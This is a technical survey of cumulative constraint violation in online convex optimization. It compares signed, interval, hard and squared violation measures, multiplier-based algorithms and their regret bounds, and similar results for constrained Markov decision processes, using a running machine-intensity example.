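# Cumulative constraint violation bounds in online convex optimization

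## Online convex optimization, regret and constraints that may be broken

Online convex optimization is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. In each round, a learner chooses an action and only afterwards finds out the loss it causes. The model makes no assumption about how the losses are generated, so an adversary may choose them. Constrained online convex optimization adds a limit on the actions, such as a budget or a cap on power, and lets the learner violate it occasionally as long as the total violation stays small. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) list applications including advertising under a budget, investment under a risk limit, power management in wireless networks, and recommendation systems with fairness requirements.

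In the historical notes of *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces online convex optimization to work by Gordon in 1999 and its name to a 2003 paper by Zinkevich. Savage had already proposed regret, its performance measure, for single decisions in 1951, and Hannan extended it to repeated games in 1957. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) introduced constraints that need to hold only over the long run.

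### One round of the game

Before play starts, the learner knows the set X of possible actions. Each action is a point in space, given by a list of numbers. X is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Its diameter D, the largest distance between two of its points, is finite. Round t then goes as follows.

1. The learner chooses an action x_t from X.
2. The environment reveals a loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t.
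3. The learner pays f_t(x_t). If g_t(x_t) ≤ 0, the action has kept the constraint; if g_t(x_t) is positive, its size says by how much the action has overstepped.
4. The learner uses everything seen so far to choose x_{t+1}.

A learner that sees g_t only after choosing x_t cannot be sure of satisfying the constraint in round t. It does know the set X, and it always chooses x_t from that set. One constraint function per round is enough because the maximum of several constraint functions is also convex and is at most zero exactly when all of them are, as Sinha and Vaze noted in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024).

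Both functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of the graph never passes below the graph. This is useful because every tangent lies on or below the graph, and so gives a lower bound on the function's value at every other point. Both functions are also Lipschitz with constant G, meaning that moving the action by a distance d changes the value by at most G·d. Some bound of this sort is necessary because, as Hazan (2019) explains in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, an opponent free to choose any scale could make the losses smaller and smaller from round to round, and the learner would never make up for the first one.

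A small example illustrates most of what follows. Someone runs a machine at an intensity x between 0 and 1. Higher intensity produces more output, so the loss is −x. The machine should not run above half intensity, so the limit is x ≤ 1/2 and the constraint function is g(x) = x − 1/2. Here D = 1 and G = 1. The loss and limit are the same in every round, which leaves little to learn but makes the calculations easy to check.

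### Regret

A total loss means little by itself, since an opponent can make every action expensive. The learner's total is therefore set against that of one fixed action u, the comparator, which an observer picks with hindsight:

Regret_T(u) = [f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T)] − [f_1(u) + … + f_T(u)].

The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. The usual aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T. The average regret per round, Regret_T(u)/T, then shrinks towards zero or below, so in the long run the learner does about as well per round as the best fixed action. A regret of O(√T) is at most some constant times √T once T is large, where the constant may depend on G and D but not on T. A tilde over the O means that the bound also omits factors of log T.

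In the constrained problem the comparator has to keep the constraint. For the machine the best such action is u = 1/2, with a total loss of −T/2. A learner who runs the machine flat out pays −T, so its regret is −T/2, better than perfect, and it oversteps the limit by 1/2 in every round. Low regret is cheap for anyone who ignores the constraint. That is why every result in this field comes as a pair of bounds, one on regret and one on total violation. (There are several ways to total violations, and they do not agree.)

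### Projected online gradient descent

Even without the constraint, always playing the action that would have been best so far does not guarantee sublinear regret against an opponent. In Orabona's counterexample, the actions lie between −1 and 1 and the losses are −x/2, x, −x, x, −x and so on. From the second round on, the action with the best record is always the one about to do worst, so the learner incurs a loss of 1 each round. The fixed action 0 would have incurred no loss, so regret grows in proportion to T.

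What works is to move a little at a time. Projected online gradient descent takes a small step from x_t in the direction in which the latest loss falls fastest, and if the step leads out of X, returns to the nearest point of X. That return is the projection. Write ∇_t for the gradient (the vector of slopes) of f_t at x_t, and η for the step size:

x_{t+1} = the point of X nearest to x_t − η∇_t.

The proof that this gives O(√T) regret takes only a few lines, and most later algorithms for constraints build on it. Take any comparator u in X. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, so

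‖x_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖x_t − η∇_t − u‖² = ‖x_t − u‖² − 2η⟨∇_t, x_t − u⟩ + η²‖∇_t‖².

Convexity gives f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ ⟨∇_t, x_t − u⟩, and the Lipschitz condition gives ‖∇_t‖ ≤ G. Putting these in and rearranging,

f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ (‖x_t − u‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

In words: whenever the learner does much worse than u in some round, its next step brings it closer to u. It cannot get closer for ever, having started at most D away. When one adds up all T rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last, which leaves

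Regret_T(u) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

A large step makes the second term large, and a small step makes the first term large. The bound is smallest at η = D/(G√T), where it equals GD√T, but this choice requires knowing the horizon T in advance. The shrinking step D/(G√t) avoids this requirement, and Hazan gives a bound for it that is 3/2 times as large and holds at every T. A guarantee that holds at every round is called "anytime".

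Suppose the machine's operator knows the limit and projects onto the range from 0 to 1/2, which has diameter 1/2. With T = 10,000, the step is 0.005, so the intensity rises from 0 to 1/2 in 100 steps and stays there. The regret is 25.25, below the guaranteed bound of 50, and the violation is zero. If the operator instead projects onto the whole range from 0 to 1, the step is 0.01 and the intensity rises past the limit to 1. The total violation is then about 4,962.

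No algorithm can do much better than √T in general. Orabona proves that for every deterministic learner, some sequence of linear losses forces regret of at least (√2/4)·GD√T, which is within a factor of three of the upper bound. In the proof, a coin toss decides whether each loss slopes up or down along the longest line through X. The learner gains nothing on average, because each toss is independent of its action. But after T tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √T, and an action chosen in hindsight can use that difference to achieve a lower total loss. Regret can be lower only when the losses are curved enough. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, gradient descent with smaller steps reduces regret to order log T.

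### Three kinds of constraint

Where g_t comes from changes the problem, and it also changes the reason for allowing violations at all.

When a constraint is fixed and known from the start, the learner could comply in every round by projecting onto the set of actions that satisfy it. This is easy for an interval, where the learner just replaces a number outside it with the nearest endpoint, but a complicated set requires solving an optimization problem in every round. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of matrices that must stay positive semidefinite, where each projection takes a full eigenvalue decomposition. To reduce the computation, they let the learner choose from a simpler set that contains the complicated one, such as a ball, and require only that the constraints hold in the long run, so individual rounds may violate them.

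Random constraints are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know, while the losses may still be arbitrary. Suppose the machine's safe speed depends on the weather and is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance, and the operator learns which only at the end of the day. The operator can use past days to estimate how likely each limit is, but must choose a speed before knowing today's limit. The standard comparator in this setting satisfies the constraint on average over the distribution. A speed of 0.5 meets this condition, although it exceeds the limit by 0.1 on half of all days.

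An adversarial constraint can be anything, and the opponent may choose it after seeing the learner's action, so 900 rounds with a limit of 0.6 don't help predict the next limit. Like most work on this setting, Sinha and Vaze assume that at least one action satisfies the constraint in every round, and they measure regret against such actions. If the limits move between 0.4 and 0.6, the comparator can run no faster than 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds it produces 1,000 units less than the comparator for random limits, so a bound on regret against it is a weaker claim. The choice of comparator also determines what any algorithm can achieve in this setting.

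In both of these settings the learner breaks constraints because it lacks information, and more computing power would not help.

### Slater's condition and the price of violation

The standard way to handle a constraint without projecting onto the feasible set is to penalize violations. The learner minimizes f(x) + λg(x) instead of f(x), where λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier or dual variable, is the penalty per unit of violation. For the machine, the penalized loss is −x + λ(x − 1/2). The best choice is full speed when λ < 1 and standstill when λ > 1, while at λ = 1 every speed gives the same loss. A multiplier fixed in advance is therefore of little use even in this simple case. An algorithm has to find λ as it runs, raising it after violations and lowering it when there is slack.

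How high might the price have to go? Slater's condition gives an answer. It requires that some action keep the constraint with room to spare: there is an x̂ in X and a margin ε > 0 with g(x̂) ≤ −ε. (For random constraints the margin need hold only on average; for adversarial ones the same action must have it in every round.) Let λ be the right price, the one at which the lowest priced loss equals the lowest loss f_best available within the constraint. Since x̂ cannot beat that lowest value,

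f_best ≤ f(x̂) + λg(x̂) ≤ f(x̂) − λε, and therefore λ ≤ (f(x̂) − f_best)/ε.

When the machine is stopped, f(x̂) = 0 and the margin is 1/2, while f_best = −1/2. The formula therefore gives an upper bound of 1 on the Lagrange multiplier, which is its exact value.

The weak point is the division by ε. An earlier algorithm for random constraints, which Yu and colleagues take as their starting point, has a bound of order √T/ε on its total violation (the plain sum of the constraint values). If the machine's limit drops from 0.5 to 0.005, the largest available margin shrinks by the same factor and the bound becomes a hundred times larger. Whether Slater's condition holds also depends on how the constraint is written. The function max(0, x − 1/2) describes the same limit as x − 1/2, but it never drops below zero and so has no margin. Sinha and Vaze object to Slater's condition partly for this reason.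 The best current rates don't require the condition. Sinha and Vaze reach O(√T) regret and O(√T log T) violation for adversarial constraints, summing only the amounts by which the limit is exceeded. Yu and colleagues obtain the same two orders for random constraints, both in expectation and with high probability, but their measure of violation lets slack in one round offset excess in another.

### What a small total leaves open

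Under bounds like these, total violation is sublinear in T, so the average overstep per round tends to zero. In the machine example with T = 10,000, suppose the oversteps total √T = 100, an average of 0.01 per round. One operator could reach that total by running at 0.51 in every round. Another could run at exactly half speed in 9,800 rounds and at full speed, twice the limit, in the other 200. Total violation and regret, the two quantities that the theory tracks, are the same for both operators, at 100 and −100. A longer horizon doesn't rule out large oversteps either. Over a million rounds, the average falls to 0.001, but a total of √T = 1,000 still allows 2,000 rounds at full speed.

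Even if the total violation grows more slowly than T, the violation in a single round can still be large. When the constraint limits wear on a bearing, it may hardly matter whether the violation occurs in one round or is spread over many. But a machine that bursts the first time it runs at twice its limit needs a bound on the violation in every round.

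## Four ways of adding up constraint violations

The two operators in the last example had the same total violation, 100, because the total was the sum of the amounts by which each exceeded the limit. Other ways of adding can give them different totals. We write v_t for the constraint value g_t(x_t) and [a]_+ for the larger of a and 0, so [v_t]_+ is the amount by which the learner violates the constraint in round t. Researchers use four totals.

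- Signed violation is v_1 + … + v_T. Slack in one round cancels excess in another.
- Interval violation is the largest sum v_s + … + v_e over any run of consecutive rounds from s to e, or 0 if all these sums are negative.
- Hard violation is [v_1]_+ + … + [v_T]_+. Nothing cancels.
- Squared violation is ([v_1]_+)² + … + ([v_T]_+)².

The table gives all four for the machine with a limit of 1/2, over 10,000 rounds. The top two rows show the operators from before.

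| Intensity | Signed | Interval | Hard | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 in every round | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Half speed in 9,800 rounds, full speed in 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Standstill and full speed in turn | 0 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Standstill for 5,000 rounds, then full speed for 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

Only the squared total differs between the two operators. In the bottom two rows, the machine runs at twice its limit half of the time, but the signed total is zero. Regret is also zero because the output is the same as if the machine ran steadily at half speed. A learner can therefore have zero regret and zero signed violation while breaking the constraint every second round.

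### The order of the totals

Three of the measures always come in the same order:

[signed violation]_+ ≤ interval violation ≤ hard violation.

The left side takes the positive part because a signed total can be negative. The left inequality holds because rounds 1 to T form an interval, so the largest interval sum is at least the signed total, and it is at least 0 by definition. The right inequality holds because each v_t is at most [v_t]_+, so the sum over any interval is at most the sum of its positive parts. That is at most the sum of the positive parts over all rounds, since positive parts are never negative.

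*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses the constraint values −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on to show how far apart the three measures can be. For even T, the signed total is 0 because the rounds cancel in pairs, while the hard violation is T/2. The interval violation is 1, because no interval adds up to more than 1 and any single round with the value +1 reaches that.

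A bound on hard violation thus also limits the signed and interval totals, but a bound on either of those does not limit hard violation. Checking the signed total in every round instead of only at the end can still miss large violations. If the machine stands still for 5,000 rounds and then runs at full speed, the running total falls to −2,500 and climbs back to zero without ever becoming positive, even though the second half alone adds up to 2,500.

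### Paying from a reserve

Interval violation has a practical meaning, which Aggarwal explains with a battery or a credit line. Suppose that a reserve of capacity R starts full. Overspending draws it down, and underspending refills it, though never above R. Let Γ_t be the amount missing from the reserve after round t. Then Γ_0 = 0 and

Γ_t = max(Γ_{t−1} + g_t(x_t), 0).

If the machine exceeds its energy allowance by +3, −5, +4, −1 and +2 units over five rounds, the amount missing from the battery after each round is 3, 0, 4, 3 and 5. In round 2 the machine saves 5 units, but the battery has room for only 3, so the other 2 are wasted. The smallest sufficient capacity is 5. The signed total is 3, and a battery of that size would run out in round 3. The hard violation is 9, nearly twice the capacity needed.

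The largest Γ_t always equals the interval violation. An interval that ends in round t is either that round alone or an extension of an interval that ends in round t−1. The largest sum ending in round t is therefore v_t, plus the largest sum ending in round t−1 if that is positive, so Γ_t is the larger of 0 and the largest sum ending in round t. The reserve covers every withdrawal if and only if R is at least the interval violation. This holds on every run, so a bound on the expected interval violation also bounds the expected capacity needed.

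The appropriate total depends on whether later restraint can make up for an earlier excess. The signed total suits an annual budget that an auditor checks once, if borrowing during the year is free and unlimited. Stored energy and borrowed money usually have a limit, so interval violation is the better measure for them.

Hard violation suits problems where each breach adds lasting damage. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of power grids, where repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress. It also mentions automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Hard violation suits that case less well, because it counts one breach of 0.5 the same as fifty breaches of 0.01.

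Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving overly safely after crashing into a wall does not make up for the crash. Hard violation counts the crash in full, though a small hard total can still include a few crashes. Aggarwal proves that hard violation is also the hardest of the first three totals to control when the learner's measurements are noisy.

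### Squaring the breaches

Squaring gives large breaches more weight. A breach of 0.5 adds as much to the squared total as 2,500 breaches of 0.01. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, proposed this measure for constraints that are fixed and known but too complicated to project onto. Their algorithm follows the gradient of the penalized loss f_t(x) + λ_t[g(x)]_+, with the multiplier λ_t = [g(x_t)]_+/(ση), where η is the step size and σ a constant. The multiplier depends only on the latest breach and keeps no memory of earlier ones. In the update the step size cancels out of the penalty:

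x_{t+1} = the point of X nearest to x_t − η∇_t − ([g(x_t)]_+/σ)·∇g(x_t).

The loss moves the action by an amount that shrinks with η. The penalty moves it back by an amount proportional to the breach, however small η is. For the machine over 10,000 rounds, the formulas allow η = 0.01 and σ = 2. The machine starts at half speed. In each round, the loss adds 0.01 to its intensity and the penalty subtracts half of the current breach. These balance at a breach of 0.02, so the machine runs at about 0.52 nearly all the time, with a hard violation of about 200 and a squared violation of about 4.

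In general, Yuan and Lamperski obtain O(√T) for both regret and squared violation. Let S be the squared violation and F the largest possible difference between two losses in one round. The gradient-descent proof, applied to the penalized loss, gives

regret + c·S/η ≤ O(√T)

for some constant c. The learner can gain at most F per round by breaking the constraint, so regret is at least −FT. Hence S is at most (η/c)·(O(√T) + FT), which is O(√T) when η is of order 1/√T.

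The sum of squared violations, S, gives only a weak bound on the violation in a single round. Each square is at most S, so no violation exceeds √S, but when S is of order √T this bound is of order T^{1/4} and grows with the horizon. Yuan and Lamperski prove that each violation is at most of order T^{−1/6} by analyzing the update itself. When the violation is at least ε, the constraint function's slope is at least of order ε by convexity, so the penalty lowers the function's value by at least order ε³. The loss can raise it by at most order η, or 1/√T. The two effects are equal when ε is of order T^{−1/6}, so a violation above that level cannot grow. The proof requires a long horizon, a constraint function whose slope changes gradually, and a first action that already meets the bound. The bound shrinks slowly with the horizon, since T^{−1/6} is still 0.1 over a million rounds, before any constants.

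To get from squared to hard violation, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the breaches and a list of T ones:

([v_1]_+ · 1 + … + [v_T]_+ · 1)² ≤ S·T, so hard violation ≤ √(TS).

The two sides are equal when the violation is the same in every round. An intensity of 0.51 in every round gives S = 1, and the hard violation is √(10,000 × 1) = 100. For the operator with 200 rounds at full speed, S = 50 and the inequality gives a bound of 707, about seven times the true value. When S is of order √T, hard violation is at most of order T^{3/4}. This is Yuan and Lamperski's bound on hard violation, which is well above the √T log T bound that Sinha and Vaze later proved.

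Converting a bound on hard violation into one on squared violation loses much less. If some action u satisfies every constraint, then g_t(x_t) ≤ g_t(u) + GD ≤ GD, so the violation in each round is at most GD, and the squared violation is at most GD times the hard violation. A bound of order √T log T on hard violation therefore gives a bound of the same order on squared violation.

Yuan and Lamperski also tested how much the signed total understates violations. They ran several algorithms on random linear losses for up to 20,000 rounds, with two-dimensional actions and the constraint |x_1| + |x_2| ≤ 1. The actions chosen by Mahdavi and colleagues' method moved back and forth across the boundary by wide margins, with a very small signed violation and a very large hard violation. Yuan and Lamperski's algorithm stayed close to the boundary.

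### Squared penalties for changing constraints

*CLASP* (Ferreira, Xavier and Soares, 2026) extends the squared bounds to constraints that change from round to round. Its algorithm takes a gradient step on the latest loss and then projects onto the actions in X that satisfy the latest constraint. It does not need to store older constraints, but each projection can itself be an optimization problem.

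Squares arise naturally from the analysis. The proof for projected gradient descent used the fact that a projection never increases the distance to a point of the set. Ferreira and colleagues use a stronger fact: if the projection moves the action by a distance d, the squared distance to every point of the set falls by at least d². The comparator belongs to every set the algorithm projects onto, and the first action is at most D away from it. The sum of all the d² is therefore at most D² plus what the gradient steps add back, which is at most a constant times the sum of the step sizes. Each breach is at most G times the distance from the action to the set that satisfies the constraint. After a small correction for the gradient step, squared violation is therefore also at most of the order of the summed step sizes.

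With steps of size t^{−β}, for any β between 0 and 1, that sum is of order T^{1−β}. Regret is O(T^{max(β, 1−β)}), and both rates match those of Yuan and Lamperski for a fixed constraint. At β = 1/2, both are O(√T). The violation bound is then only slightly better than the squared bound that follows from Sinha and Vaze's result, and it implies a weaker hard bound than theirs.

The larger gain is for strongly convex losses. Step sizes proportional to 1/t sum to order log T, so regret and squared violation are both O(log T). By Cauchy–Schwarz, hard violation is then O(√(T log T)), the same order that Sinha and Vaze prove for such losses. Their bound on hard violation does not imply a logarithmic bound on squared violation, so CLASP's guarantee is stronger in this case.

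### Cancellation in constrained Markov decision processes

The same cancellation is a problem in reinforcement learning. A constrained Markov decision process describes a task with several steps, in which each action also affects the learner's next state. The learner plays K episodes. For each one it picks a policy, a rule for choosing actions in every state, and the policy's expected cost should stay below a threshold. An episode corresponds to a round, and the expected cost minus the threshold corresponds to v_t. Because the constraint applies to the expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can exceed the threshold by chance even when the hard violation is zero. Researchers often call the signed sum weak or soft violation and the hard sum strong violation.

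Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, compared two families of algorithms. For algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode, they bounded hard violation by order √K. For algorithms with a multiplier, which need less computation, they could bound only the signed total, a measure that permits "error cancellations". They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

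The cause lay in the algorithms as well as the proofs. As the multiplier rises and falls, the policy can swing forever between unsafe and overly safe, satisfying the constraint only on average, much as the machine's best speed jumps when the price passes 1. Müller and colleagues observed these swings in simulations of a small, randomly generated task with five states and five actions. The standard multiplier method did better than theirs on the signed measures but kept violating the constraint. A higher learning rate made the swings faster but did not change their size.

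To damp the swings, they added a term that rewards randomness in the policy and another that keeps the multiplier small. Their algorithm was the first to update policy and multiplier together with a proven sublinear bound on hard violation and a reasonable amount of computation. The bound was of order K^0.93, which is about 380,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K. A year earlier, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had reached √K, up to logarithmic factors, with a method that needs more computation.

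Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) then obtained that rate efficiently in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their multiplier takes only two values, zero when the constraint appears to hold and a large fixed value when it does not. Zuo and colleagues reduced hard violation further, to a constant up to logarithmic factors, by tightening the threshold with a safety margin that shrinks as the learner gains experience. A hard total requires the margin to match the error in every episode, whereas a signed total would only require the margins to add up to as much as the errors. The tighter threshold raises their regret bound to order K^{5/6}, where regret also counts only the episodes in which the learner does worse than the best safe policy.

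Both of these results assume Slater's condition. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, do not require it and allow losses and constraints to change arbitrarily between episodes. Their regret and hard violation are both of order √K up to logarithms, even for very large sets of states, if costs and transitions depend linearly on known features. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), however, still bounds the positive part of the signed sum.

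### One abbreviation for several sums

Many papers abbreviate cumulative constraint violation to CCV but define it differently. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025), for example, uses the full name for the signed sum and adds "positive" for the hard sum. The table compares this paper with four others.

| Paper | Meaning of "cumulative constraint violation" or CCV | Name or symbol for the hard sum |
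|---|---|---|
| Sinha and Vaze | Hard sum | CCV |
| Yu and colleagues | Signed sum | Hard constraint violation |
| Aggarwal | Positive part of the signed sum | Hard violation, ICV |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Signed sum for CCV_T, with a further subscript for the other sums | CCV_{T,1} |
| *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs* | Signed sum | Positive cumulative constraint violation |

Two papers can therefore both report a CCV of order √T but measure different quantities, depending on where their formulas take the positive part. If it is outside the sum or missing, slack in some rounds can offset violations in others, whereas taking it inside the sum prevents this.

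## Fixed, known constraints: replacing projection with a price on violation

When the constraint is fixed and known, Mahdavi and colleagues allow violations to save computing time. They project onto a ball that contains the feasible set, which only requires rescaling a vector when it is too long.

They also had a use in mind for which single violations are harmless. In batch learning, each round processes one random training example, and at the end the user keeps only the average x̄ of all the actions. Since g is convex,

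g(x̄) ≤ [g(x_1) + … + g(x_T)]/T.

Sublinear signed violation therefore makes the average action nearly feasible, even if individual actions are far from feasible. The machine that alternates between standstill and full speed has an average speed of exactly 1/2. That is fine for a procedure that only outputs the average, but useless to someone who has to run the machine.

Barrier methods already avoided both projections and violations by adding a term to the loss that grows without limit near the boundary of the feasible set, and they reach O(√T) regret. But they need second derivatives in every round, which takes a lot of computation when actions have many coordinates, and for many sets it is unclear how to build a suitable barrier efficiently.

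### A penalty of fixed weight

The simplest substitute for projection is a penalty of fixed weight w. The learner runs gradient descent on f_t(x) + w[g(x)]_+ and projects only onto the ball. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that for every w > 0, an opponent who knows w can choose losses and a constraint function that make either regret or hard violation grow in proportion to T.

The machine example shows why. Let the loss be −ax, with a > w. Below the limit, each step raises the intensity by ηa. Above it, the penalty subtracts ηw, so each step still raises the intensity by η(a − w). The intensity eventually reaches its maximum, and the hard violation then grows by 1/2 in every round.

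For weights below 1, the published proof is essentially this argument with a = 1. For larger weights, it uses a different argument, which relies on the claim that the penalized and constrained problems have different solutions. That claim is not always true, because the penalized loss can have its minimum at the boundary, where [g]_+ has a kink. For example, with a loss of −x and a weight of 2, both problems have their solution at 1/2. The theorem still holds, because the opponent can always make the losses steeper than the weight.

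A learner who knows in advance how steep the losses can get is in a better position. Let G bound the slopes as before, and let ρ > 0 be the smallest slope of g on the boundary of the feasible set. Mahdavi (2014), in *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization*, uses the fact that, for a single loss function, any weight above G/ρ gives the penalized problem the same solution as the constrained one. The same threshold works against changing losses. Let d_t be the distance from x_t to the feasible set. Outside the set the penalty pulls the action back with a strength of at least wρ, and the loss pushes it outwards with at most G, so one gradient step gives

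d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² − 2η(wρ − G)d_t + η²G²(1 + w)².

Summing over all rounds shows that d_1 + … + d_T is of order 1/η + ηT, which is O(√T) when η is of order 1/√T. Hard violation is at most G times that sum, and regret is O(√T) by the usual proof. But the learner must know ρ. If ρ is small, the weight w has to be large, and the regret bound grows in proportion to 1 + w.

### A price that moves

Mahdavi and colleagues let the algorithm find the weight as it runs, without using ρ. They work with the function

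L_t(x, λ) = f_t(x) + λg(x) − (δη/2)λ²,

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, η the step size and δ a constant. In each round the algorithm takes a step downhill in x and a step uphill in λ, starting from λ_1 = 0:

1. The learner plays x_t and pays f_t(x_t).
2. The action moves: x_{t+1} = the point of X nearest to x_t − η(∇f_t(x_t) + λ_t∇g(x_t)).
3. The price moves: λ_{t+1} = [λ_t + η(g(x_t) − δηλ_t)]_+.

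Without the last term in step 3, the price would rise by η times each breach and fall by η times any slack. The extra term also lowers the price slightly in every round. If g never exceeds B on the ball, this keeps the price below B/(δη), which is of order √T. Some such limit is necessary because the price multiplies the slope of g in step 2, so a very high price would move the action much too far.

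When the machine starts from standstill with T = 10,000, η = 0.01 and δ = 4, the price takes about 280 rounds to reach 1, and by then the machine is running at full speed. The price keeps rising while the machine runs above the limit, so the intensity falls past the limit to about 0.1 before rising again. These swings take about 630 rounds each and die out so slowly that after 10,000 rounds the intensity still moves between roughly 0.43 and 0.65. The signed violation is just under 500, and the hard violation is a little over 1,000.

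### Where the exponent 3/4 comes from

The analysis applies the proof for projected gradient descent twice, once to the action and once to the price. Let u be any feasible action and λ any fixed non-negative number, which the algorithm never sees. The first application gives

L_t(x_t, λ_t) − L_t(u, λ_t) ≤ (‖x_t − u‖² − ‖x_{t+1} − u‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)·(slope in x)²,

and the second gives

L_t(x_t, λ) − L_t(x_t, λ_t) ≤ ((λ − λ_t)² − (λ − λ_{t+1})²)/(2η) + (η/2)·(slope in λ)².

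When one adds the two lines, L_t(x_t, λ_t) cancels. The squared slopes are at most 2G²(1 + λ_t²) and 2B² + 2δ²η²λ_t², where B now bounds the absolute value of g. Both contain λ_t², which could be large. But the leak term in L_t contributes (δη/2)λ_t² to the left side, and this outweighs them if δ ≥ 2(G² + δ²η²). For small η, δ = 4G² is enough. Since u is feasible, λ_t g(u) is never positive and can go too. Write V for the signed violation g(x_1) + … + g(x_T). Summing over all rounds leaves

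Regret_T(u) + λV − (λ²/2)(δηT + 1/η) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηT(G² + B²).

This holds for every λ ≥ 0, so it holds for the one that makes the left side largest:

Regret_T(u) + ([V]_+)²/(2(δηT + 1/η)) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηT(G² + B²).

With η of order 1/√T, the right side and the denominator are both of order √T. Dropping the squared term gives regret of O(√T). For the violation, regret has to move to the other side, and there the trouble starts, because its only general floor is −FT, where F is again the largest possible difference between two losses in one round. Hence

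([V]_+)² ≤ O(√T)·(O(√T) + FT) = O(T^{3/2}), and V ≤ O(T^{3/4}).

The exponent 3/4 is half of 1/2 + 1, and the 1 comes from the lower bound of −FT on regret. If regret could not fall below −√T, the same inequality would give a violation bound of order √T.

λ multiplies the plain sum of the constraint values, so the proof bounds only the signed total. The constants are also large. For the machine with 10,000 rounds, the inequality guarantees a regret of at most 175 and a signed violation of at most about 3,190, although running at its maximum in every round would give only 5,000. Over a million rounds, with η = 0.001, the bound on signed violation is about 100,000 out of a possible 500,000.

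Mahdavi, Yang and Jin (2012), in *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization*, reduce the argument to a template. Any algorithm that satisfies

Regret + (violation)²/T^{1−α} ≤ O(T^{1−β})

has regret of O(T^{1−β}) and violation of O(T^{1−α/2}). They use it for a learner who draws one of K actions at random in each round, under a constraint whose coefficients the learner sees only with noise. There the expected regret is at most 3√(T ln K), and the signed violation is again O(T^{3/4}) in expectation.

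The original algorithm also works when the learner can only measure g at two points near its action in each round. The learner estimates the slope of g from the difference between the two values, and Mahdavi and colleagues obtain regret and violation bounds of the same orders in expectation.

### Aiming below the limit

A learner can remove the signed violation altogether by aiming for a stricter limit. The algorithm runs with g(x) + γ in place of g(x), for a small margin γ > 0. The bound above then applies to the sum of g(x_t) + γ, which is V + γT, so

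V ≤ C·T^{3/4} − γT

for some constant C. With γ = C·T^{−1/4} the right side is zero.

The loss goes up because the algorithm now competes with the best action inside the smaller set. The multiplier of the tightened problem is the rate at which the best total loss changes with the margin γ. At the solution, the slope of the total loss equals the multiplier times the slope of g. The total loss has slope at most GT, and we assume g has slope at least ρ on the boundary of the tightened set, so the multiplier is at most GT/ρ. The best total loss therefore rises by at most γGT/ρ, which is of order T^{3/4}. Regret grows from O(√T) to O(T^{3/4}), and the long-term violation is at most zero.

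For the machine over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee of about 3,190 requires a margin of about 0.32. The operator would aim for an intensity of 0.18 instead of 0.5 and give up nearly two thirds of the permitted output. A margin of 0.05 would have been enough in the run described earlier, but the guarantee requires more because its constant covers the worst case. The margin lowers the average intensity but not the size of the swings, so the machine can still exceed its limit in single rounds.

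### Different speeds for the action and the price

Mahdavi and colleagues considered T^{3/4} unsatisfactory and improved it for linear constraints with a method called mirror prox. It exploits the fact that the learner knows the constraint before seeing the loss. From its current position the algorithm takes a provisional step using the constraint alone, and the learner plays the action it reaches. Once the loss is known, the algorithm goes back to the starting position and steps again, using the slopes it found at the provisional point. For linear constraints, the errors from the constraint part then cancel, so no term in λ_t² remains and the leak can be almost zero. With one constraint the key inequality becomes

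Regret_T(u) + ([V]_+)²/(2(1 + 1/η)) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T.

A step size of T^{−1/3} gives O(T^{2/3}) regret. The signed total violation V satisfies V² ≤ O(T^{1/3})·FT, so it is also O(T^{2/3}). Adding a margin of order T^{−1/3} to the constraints reduces this total to zero while keeping regret at O(T^{2/3}). The theorem applies only when T ≥ 164(m + 1)³, where m is the number of constraints.

Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2015), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints*, reached the same pair of exponents for any convex constraint, with ordinary gradient steps. They gave the action and the price separate step sizes, of order t^{−β} for the action and t^{β−1} for the price, with β between 0 and 1. The leak shrinks like t^{−β}. At β = 1/2 both step sizes shrink at the same speed, and the bounds are the original √T and T^{3/4}. With a larger β the price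 moves in bigger steps than the action and so reacts faster to violations. In general,

regret is O(T^{max(β, 1−β)}) and signed violation is O(T^{1−β/2}).

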